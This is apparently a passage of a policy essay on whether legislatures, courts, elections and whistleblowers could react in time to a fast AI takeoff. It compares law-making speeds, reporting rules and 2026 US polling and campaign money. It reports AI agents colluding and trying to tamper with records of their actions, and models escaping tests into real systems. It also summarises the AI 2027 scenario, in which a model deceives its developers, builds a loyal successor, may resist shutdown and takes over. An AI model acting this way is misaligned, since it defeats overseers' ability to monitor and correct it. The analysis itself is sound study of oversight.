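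The technology also changed during the negotiations. The 2021 proposal had no rules written for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and negotiators had to decide how to regulate such models partway through the legislative process.

American states have been faster. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced models, took just under nine months from introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature on 29 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that legislators could not act on the bill for the first month, but that in September they suspended several procedural rules and got an amended text through both chambers in eight days. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law took effect on 1 January 2026, almost exactly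 a year after its introduction.

California took longer than a count from that introduction suggests, because the same senator had already carried a broader bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. The governor vetoed it. The governor then asked a group of experts to work out a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). About 23 months passed between the introduction of the vetoed bill in February 2024 and a law taking effect.

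In New York, most of the delay came after legislators had voted. According to Open States, the Senate version of the RAISE Act, a similar law, went to committee on 27 March 2025 and passed both houses by 12 June, eleven weeks later. It didn't reach the governor until 9 December. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that New York legislators traditionally hold a bill until the governor asks for it, and that she can wait until the end of the year to ask for a controversial one. She signed it on 19 December and negotiated amendments, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*), 21 months after the bill went to committee.

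Lawmakers can also delay or narrow a law after passing it. The EU took only about eight months to amend the AI Act, but part of the amendment postponed other obligations. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and it took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*), six days before the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, would have applied. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. In the United States, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one, and California moved the start of another AI law from January to August 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

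### What made emergency laws fast

The United States has passed major laws much more quickly in emergencies. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001. That was 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Much of the law took effect immediately.

President Trump signed the CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion for the COVID-19 pandemic, on 27 March 2020, eight days after Senate leaders introduced their version. The first public reports of an outbreak in Wuhan had appeared 87 days before the signature, on 31 December 2019, and the first relief payments reached bank accounts around 11 April, so the whole response took about 102 days. Most of that time passed before the bill was introduced, while the outbreak was being detected and gaining policymakers' attention.

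Agreement among leaders helped in both cases. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1 and the CARES Act by 96 to 0. It also helped that nobody could deny something terrible had happened. But a shocking event is not enough by itself. A gunman killed twenty children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, and four months later a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate.

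The US responses to the September 11 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic relied partly on existing proposals and systems. The Bush administration sent Congress a draft bill within about a week of the attacks, and officials had sought some of its surveillance powers for years. In 2020, the Senate put its pandemic relief package into an unrelated tax bill that the House had already passed, which saved a procedural step. The tax authorities already had millions of people's bank details, so they could send payments without waiting for a new agency. Australia, by contrast, plans to set up a new regulator for AI.

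Existing drafts have already influenced AI legislation. Illinois enacted an AI safety law in July 2026 that closely follows those of California and New York, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Its sponsors could work from those two laws, so most of the arguments over wording had already taken place elsewhere.

Leaders have disagreed about whether to slow AI development. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed a slower pace, but President Trump dismissed the calls and called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, as WLRN reports. Trump then signed voluntary standards with company leaders, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. By 23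 November, none of the three proposals for emergency shutdown powers in California and Congress had become law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

The emergency laws are also an imperfect guide to how fast a government could restrain an AI developer. One gave government agencies new powers, and the other mostly gave out money. Neither had to stop a rich company from doing what it most wanted. A law that did would probably face lawsuits and take longer to enforce.

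### Takeoffs of three months, one year and five years

Nobody knows when the point of no return would come. The cases below assume it comes halfway through the takeoff, so institutions would have the warning period plus half the takeoff to respond. For comparison, responses took 1.5 months for the PATRIOT Act, 3.4 for the CARES Act, 8 for the EU amendment, 12 for SB 53, 21 for the RAISE Act and 63 for the AI Act.

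| Length of takeoff | Warning | Time available | Responses that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.5 months | PATRIOT Act, with less than a day to spare |
| 3 months | 1 year | 13.5 months | Both emergency laws, the EU amendment, SB 53 |
| 1 year | None | 6 months | Both emergency laws |
| 1 year | 1 year | 18 months | Both emergency laws, the EU amendment, SB 53 |
| 5 years | None | 30 months | All except the AI Act |
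| 5 years | 1 year | 42 months | All except the AI Act |

These results favor the AI laws because their times run from the day each law was proposed, which leaves out the time needed for detection and attention. With a three-month takeoff and a year's warning, SB 53 would fit in the available time only if a legislator introduced it within six weeks of the first public evidence. If the count starts with the vetoed 2024 bill, California took 23 months, which would be too long for every case except the five-year takeoffs.

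In the last case, the AI Act would have been in force for about three months at the point of no return, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models would not yet have applied.

If the point of no return came at the very end of the takeoff, the extra time would help public institutions mainly in longer takeoffs. A one-year takeoff with a year's warning would leave 24 months, enough for the RAISE Act, and a five-year takeoff with the same warning would leave 72 months, enough even for the AI Act. A three-month takeoff without warning would leave three months, still too short for the CARES Act.

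Warning matters more than the length of the takeoff in these cases. When the point of no return is halfway through the takeoff, a month of extra warning adds as much time to respond as two extra months of takeoff. A three-month takeoff with a year's warning leaves more than twice as much time as a one-year takeoff with none. So the public would have reason to care how early the evidence comes out, even if it could not change how fast AI improves.

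### The election calendar

Elections come on fixed dates, however fast AI is moving. Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, and it takes office in January 2027. The next federal general election is on 7 November 2028. The Congress elected then takes office on 3 January 2029, and the next president on 20 January.

If a takeoff were equally likely to start at any point in the two-year cycle of federal general elections, a three-month takeoff would have a one-in-eight chance of including an election. A one-year takeoff would have a one-in-two chance, and a five-year takeoff would include two or three elections. If the point of no return came halfway through the takeoff, the chance of an election before that point would fall to one in sixteen for the three-month takeoff and one in four for the one-year takeoff.

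Kokotajlo's median forecast puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. If a one-year takeoff began soon afterwards, in May, its halfway point would fall around election day in November, two months before the new Congress could act. The officials who mattered would be the president elected in 2024 and the Congress elected in 2026, although the approaching election would give some of them a reason to listen to voters.

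The calendar also slows ordinary legislation. When the AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the House had one working week left before it recessed until after the midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. Disputes over which committee handles AI can take up new members' first months, even when they arrive with a mandate.

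### Whether speed alone decides the matter

The public's influence depends partly on how fast AI advances, though the table might suggest that speed is the only factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, explains why speed is so damaging with a thought experiment in which the technological and political changes of the past century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide on a response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

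People and institutions do not speed up as easily as technology. If they did, a tenfold acceleration would only make the same events happen sooner. The paper compares speeding up technology alone to a century in which technology advanced as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

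Some fixed delays remain even in an emergency. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one possible reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice. Two consecutive notice periods of that length would take up about a third of a three-month takeoff that came without warning.

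The same takeoff can leave the public with enough time or far too little, depending on when the response starts. Less capable AI may cause visible trouble years before a takeoff. OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If that attack counts as the first public evidence and a one-year takeoff starts in May 2028, the public would have about 21 months of warning and about 27 months to respond. That would be enough for a law that took as long as New York's, though more than four of those months have already passed.

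Earlier evidence gives people more time to respond only if they accept that it matters. They may decide that an incident was harmless, or get used to incidents as more of them happen without a catastrophe. The Australian prime minister thought the Medicare breach did little direct damage, but his government acted on it anyway, while Trump dismissed the larger danger after a more serious hack.

A government may also already have the law it needs. The European Commission no longer needs new legislation to act against developers of advanced models, so most of its response time is now spent on detection and enforcement. But its power to withdraw a model from the market would do little about a model that a company used only for its own research.

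American courts have not been especially quick, even when applying existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and asked in September for a temporary order barring it from developing new models without outside safeguards, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. In between, OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, and a judge sent it back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed the request, and it is doubtful that an order under Florida law would apply outside the state.

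OpenAI could therefore stop within days, while a state was still seeking a court order to stop it. The pause may have given the public what it wanted, but OpenAI decided when it began and would decide when it ended. Public pressure may have contributed, and the prospect of a court order can change a company's behaviour before a judge issues it, but the dates alone don't show how much either influenced OpenAI.

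A fast government response can also weaken public control, because the quickest way to act is usually to give the executive more power. A president with the authority to halt an AI project might also use it to take the project over, or to spare a favoured company while stopping its rivals. If courts and legislators could not check these decisions before the takeoff ended, the public would have little influence over the result even though the government had responded in time.

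Both emergency laws show how this can happen. When Trump signed the CARES Act, he said in a statement that the inspector general overseeing part of the money could not report to Congress without presidential supervision. Congress had set many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006. The government used one section of the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, which the public learned only in 2013. Congress had passed the act in six weeks, but did not end the programme until 2015, more than thirteen years later.

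## Whether the public would find out in time

A legislature or court can respond to a takeoff only once somebody outside the developer knows that it has begun.

### Why a takeoff could happen out of sight

Developers often use an AI system inside the company before they release it, and sometimes they never release it. AI that does AI research would first be used this way, which is called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why internal deployment is hard to observe from outside. When a company sells a model, users, journalists, independent researchers and competitors all learn something about it, whether the company likes it or not. They have no such access to a model that stays inside the company. Employees may also have a version with fewer safeguards and wider powers, such as permission to start training runs. An outsider who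 tests the public product may be studying a weaker or more restricted system than the one doing the research.

A software-driven takeoff would leave few physical traces because it needs no new factories or chips. Data centres are hard to hide, but they look much the same from outside whether their chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to develop the next model.

People who followed only Anthropic's products in 2026 could have missed a change of this kind. METR's evidence that the company was speeding up was clear only when it included unreleased models, and METR had data on those models because Anthropic let it investigate inside the company.

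Complete secrecy seems unlikely, because developers have good reasons to talk about their progress. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Around the start of September, OpenAI told journalists that its latest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But companies choose what to announce, and outsiders can't easily tell a real milestone from advertising.

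### How long outsiders waited in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Those organisations could use it to secure their own software. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company announced a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards. So for about two months the public knew such a model existed but could not try it. Epoch AI, which had only public evidence, concluded in June that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

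Anthropic had a good reason for the restriction, and the same reason would apply to any more dangerous model that came later. As AI becomes more capable, the case for keeping it inside the company gets stronger, and the public can learn least about models that are kept there.

In the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, about 1,200 internal agents were supposed to work separately on security tests. According to Chan and colleagues, they began to cooperate and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. That is worrying for any regulator relying on a company's own records. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken out of tests and entered real computer systems. OpenAI's disclosure may have encouraged Anthropic to come forward, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

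Congress had a first bill within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and California sued in November. According to Goryachev's website, a bill before the House would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The Secretary could use that power only after learning of an incident.

The Australian government did not learn of the June Medicare breach until September, and it announced its planned regulator in November. A duty to report quickly would have shortened the delay, but only from August, because OpenAI itself did not know about the breach before then. A developer would almost certainly notice if its own research became ten times as fast, but it could miss what some of its AI systems were doing, especially if thousands of them were at work.

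### What developers have to report

When Kwon and Casper compared the main rules in January 2026, California, New York and the European Union had all tried to cover internal deployment to some extent. The European rules include a code of practice that tells developers who sign it how to meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Rules | Regular information about internal use | Serious incidents | An important omission |
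|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Confidential summaries of risk every quarter | Report within 15 days | No register of the developers it covers |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Confidential summaries of risk every quarter | Report within 72 hours | No protection for whistleblowers |
| EU code of practice | A general description of the company's safety procedures | Report even if the model is never released | Detailed model reports only for models on the market |

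Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both also make large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Developers must review those assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that a model helping hundreds of its researchers was still being tested.

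The quarterly summaries go to state officials, who can pass them to other parts of government. Developers' mandatory public reports are tied to model releases. Officials do not receive the underlying test results and cannot independently check what a company tells them. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at the plants, with live access to monitoring data.

Quarterly reports are also too slow for a fast takeoff. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, three months would bring two and a half years' worth of progress. A takeoff lasting three months might be over before the first report that mentioned it. Developers are supposed to report substantial changes to a model sooner, but they decide what counts as substantial. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day in February. By March it could be far more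 capable, even though no single day's change seemed worth reporting.

The AI Act may reach further than the state laws. Kwon and Casper think it covers most systems that a company uses internally in the EU, although parts of this reading are untested. But a system that a Californian company used only in California might never come under European rules. A federal bill from September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and training data, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask, and the bill has no way to enforce its rules on a system that never leaves the company.

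None of these rules directly addresses whether a takeoff has begun. Chan and colleagues want developers to report indicators that would help answer that question, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, because that would improve estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Other reports would cover incidents involving internal systems and how a company decides to give those systems a bigger role.

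Anthropic already publishes some figures on how much of its work AI does. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Regular figures like these could give the public months of warning, but Anthropic publishes them voluntarily and could stop. Some indicators would also mislead people. The share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, a far bigger change than the doubling in the speed of its progress.

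Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to better reporting. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Inspectors might therefore need little more than permission to read these records. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to force developers to be more transparent as part of a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040.

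*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) makes the narrower proposal that developers should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk arising from AI-accelerated research. That would help officials act early, but they would decide whether to tell the public, and people in other countries would depend on a foreign government to pass on the warning.

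### Employees who speak out

Employees can reveal what a company has not reported if they know about it and are willing to take the risk. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models and notices that progress has suddenly sped up might not be covered. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and must update them monthly on what it is doing in response. In a three-month takeoff, an employee who waited for the first update would have used up a third of the time.

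A federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect people who disclose security weaknesses or threats to public safety, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, along with double back pay and their legal costs. Because these remedies come after the retaliation, they would help mainly by making people less afraid to speak. The same newsletter describes a proposal to protect warnings of critical harm even where nobody has broken a law, which matters because a company can start a takeoff legally.

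Many employees have already spoken publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people who work on AI asked the US government for help in planning a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press.

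Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. This made the warning harder to dismiss, since Hubinger still worked there. According to Reporter.gr, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, but also that he had found Anthropic's safety work sincere. He did not think any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

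The public learned from Coxon's posts how worried insiders were, but very little about how close a takeoff was. The version of the posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* contains no internal measurements or documents. Coxon drew much attention to the problem without giving a legislature or court much new evidence to act on.

Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He put more hope in agreements between American developers to limit their pace, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more workable. The heads of four leading developers backed a slower pace that month, but they had other reasons to, and it is hard to say how much he contributed.

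### The leak in AI 2027

The most detailed account of a leak changing the course of a takeoff is fictional. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows an invented American developer called OpenBrain. In the first half, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the public falls further and further behind:

- **January 2027:** OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of its algorithmic research. It calls the model too dangerous to release, and only about 200 of its own staff and 50 government officials know what it can do, apart from some Chinese spies.
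- **March:** Its successor, Agent-3, is better than any human programmer.
- **May:** Security rules push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain reads that as external deployment and shows it nothing.
- **June:** OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. It needs only 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3.
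- **July:** The company releases a smaller and less capable version of Agent-3. Only 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, and 60% disapprove.
- **September:** Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Safety researchers find signs that it is working against the company and describe them in a memo.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, and the public learns of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

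In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any real chance of keeping control, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead to a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They catch Agent-4 lying, the company shuts it down, and its replacements remain under human control. If two of the ten members had changed sides, either vote would have gone the other way.

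The leak comes seven months after OpenBrain automates coding, so the warning W is minus seven months. The point of no return comes about nine months after coding is automated, so P is nine months. The public and its institutions therefore have W + P, or two months, to respond. Counting the takeoff from August, when AI can do all of the research, would change W and P but not their sum. Congress could pass a law in two months if it moved as fast as it did on the PATRIOT Act, but not if it moved only as fast as it did on the CARES Act. The committee can act sooner because it needs only a contract and its members already have access to the company.

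Even the successful leak gains little time. In the second ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the first. Researchers use those months to build a safer system, but most legislatures would need longer to act.

### What made the leak matter

The first ending is the one Kokotajlo and his colleagues found most plausible. For the second, they looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. The second ending is useful for working out what a leak would have to achieve, but it is not evidence that a real leak would succeed.

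The whistleblower needs something specific to leak. OpenBrain's researchers have test results suggesting that one particular model is deceiving them, whereas Coxon provided no such results. The researchers find these signs before the model can hide them. At least one person who has seen the memo is still willing to leak it after the company has pushed out many of the likeliest whistleblowers. Of the 250 people who officially know about Agent-2 in January, only ten work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

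The public already distrusts OpenBrain when the leak comes, so people are ready to listen. They also don't have to wait for a new law, because the government is already involved in the project. If only the officials inside OpenBrain had learned of the memo, they might have kept it secret to protect the lead over China.

A harder condition to meet is that Agent-4 lets people shut it down. The AI Futures Project now thinks it plausible that such a system would resist, and *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores that possibility. If Agent-4 ran the company's cybersecurity, as it does in the scenario, it might learn of the committee's decision in time to prevent the shutdown. The leak would then have come too late, even though the public had persuaded the committee.

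Another criticism is that the government is too competent. Within weeks of the leak, the White House has helped create a committee that understands the problem well enough to vote on it and can make the company obey. A reader commenting on the later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also identifies a competent US government as one of its assumptions. Washington's slow reaction to the Hugging Face attack gives the criticism some support.

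The criticism is less convincing when applied to everything the government does in *AI 2027*. Officials fail to stop China from stealing Agent-2, accept OpenBrain's assurances for months, and in the first ending help make the fatal decision. But the second ending needs them to act quickly and well at the moment that matters most. If they took four months to set up the committee, people would already have lost control.

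In the scenario, the public gains little power even after the leak informs it. By March 2028 most Americans want AI development to stop, but superintelligence arrives the next month. OpenBrain then releases a version with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. One of the scenario's writers told Lawfare that the Oversight Committee ends up in control because its members choose the AI's goals.

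Fear of another leak still gives the public some protection, and is one reason the committee lets both main parties use its AI equally in the 2028 election. During the campaign, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and wins the election easily.

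## Elections, legislatures and courts

Once people know about a danger from AI, their opinion changes what a developer does only if they care enough to base their votes on it and the officials who want those votes then make and enforce a binding rule. The United States in 2026 is the best-documented case, because a series of alarming incidents, a national election and a court fight over AI all happened that year.

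### What Americans think about AI

Most Americans are worried about AI, though how many depends on the question. In a Politico poll published on 16 September 2026, 63% said that AI could destroy humanity one day. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, this figure includes everyone who rated the risk anywhere from "moderate" to "certain". In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted development to continue.

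A stricter question produced a lower figure. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack between the two polls. But the wording also matters, because many people who see a moderate risk of something would not call it likely.

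Support for regulation is broader than fear of extinction. The Pew Research Center found that 58% of adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By late September, more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac University that they preferred candidates who backed stricter safeguards. An Associated Press poll from the same month found that about 60% of voters, with little difference between the parties, wanted limits on new data centres. The parties differed more on AI's environmental effects, with about two thirds of Democrats extremely or very concerned, compared with four in ten Republicans.

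These are large majorities by the standards of American politics. But support is easy to express in a poll, because respondents don't have to give anything up for a pause.

### How much AI counts when people vote

Salience is how high people rank an issue when they vote or name the country's problems. It matters because politicians can ignore the majority's view on an issue if those people will vote for them anyway.

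Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1%. Its share had not been higher in any month since March, and the Hugging Face attack in July barely changed it. The September survey began a week before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so it may have missed much of the reaction to his warning.

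In the survey that Jain describes, voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than the average voter to treat it as a priority. Roughly 7% of them ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with 6% of all voters. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI that high.

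The November exit polls look completely different. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC's poll called AI and data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%).

Differences between the questions explain most of the gap. Gallup offers no list, so respondents have to think of AI before any other problem. Voters in the exit poll were given AI by name to rate, and could call five different issues crucial. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important issue. Timing may account for some of the rest, since the campaign drew voters' attention to data centres for two months after Gallup's September survey began.

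The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people can oppose for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, published in The Conversation, reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. The 56% is therefore good evidence that voters cared about something related to AI, but much weaker evidence that they wanted Congress to prevent a takeoff.

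### Why fear of extinction moves so few votes

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological reasons for the low salience of AI risk. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. In the paper's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, so its low salience is not unique to the United States. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

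The paper was written by people who want to mobilise the public, and it tested reactions to messages rather than votes. Still, events in 2026 went roughly as they would have predicted. Americans had heard for years that AI might kill them, but they organised against data centres near their homes.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will make people care more about AI as a whole and so demand laws against the larger risks. That depends on politicians also addressing those risks when people complain about, for example, their electricity bills. They also point out that elites and institutions mostly decide issues that few people care much about, so a small group of executives and officials would want the public to care little about AI during a takeoff.

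Public concern about an issue can rise quickly after a shock that people feel. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who named an economic problem as the country's most important problem rose from 38% in early January 2008 to 61% in early April. In the autumn of 2001, the share fell from 39% to 20% in about a month, presumably because the September 11 attacks drew attention away from the economy. So a public that noticed a takeoff might start to care within weeks. But in 2008 people were seeing the damage in their own finances, whereas a takeoff inside a company might not affect anyone's life until it was nearly over.

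In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicted in mid-2026 that AI policy would be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, because lost jobs and AI-assisted attacks would make it personal for voters. The paper also warned that the longer serious policymaking was delayed, the more likely Congress would be to respond to a crisis with a hasty, badly designed law. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right, that election will come about half a year after the Automated Coder arrives.

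### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the election, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It favoured a single national approach to AI regulation and planned to spend up to $125 million. It intended to advertise on whatever issues voters already cared about, such as immigration, even if that meant leaving AI out.

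A rival network, Public First, supported stricter rules. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. HR NEWS (2026) notes that this was a contest between parts of the AI industry and that both sides had commercial interests in the result.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records, reports that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent more in his favour. He lost by about four points. His opponent also had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and a $10 million campaign funded by Michael Bloomberg,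 so nobody can say whether the AI money decided the race. Bores said the money had mostly drawn attention to AI.

The networks then pulled back, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested races in the general election. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

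Campaigners for regulation took the retreat as proof that public anger had beaten the industry. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressives, said "the pressure is working". Brockman's explanation partly supports them. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*, he wrote that the super PAC kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become a distraction for people there, which suggests embarrassment within OpenAI as much as fear of voters.

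The money may also have had its effect before the general election began. The New York Times found that the four main AI super PACs had spent heavily in safe seats, and that the candidates they backed almost always won. In a safe seat the primary usually decides who becomes the representative, so by November most voters there have no real choice to make about AI. A donor who wants influence over the next Congress gains more from a grateful incumbent than from spending heavily on a close race that the donor's candidate might lose. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center expected the spending to produce results once the new Congress took office.

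Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The three losing candidates it names were all Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, so their defeats don't show that AI money hurt them. Common Dreams reports on a pre-election poll published by Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong regulation. About three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said that money from AI super PACs would make them less likely to support a candidate. But the pollster told respondents about the money, while voters who see an advertisement about immigration may not know that an AI super PAC paid for it.

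### The midterm result

Democrats won both houses on 3 November. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also flipped six governorships, and candidates who had campaigned partly on halting data centres won in Texas and Georgia.

How much AI contributed is uncertain. The researchers writing for The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party loyalty, ideology and demographics. But opposition to data centres may partly reflect dislike of President Trump, who championed them. Voters were also more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of those opponents still voted Republican.

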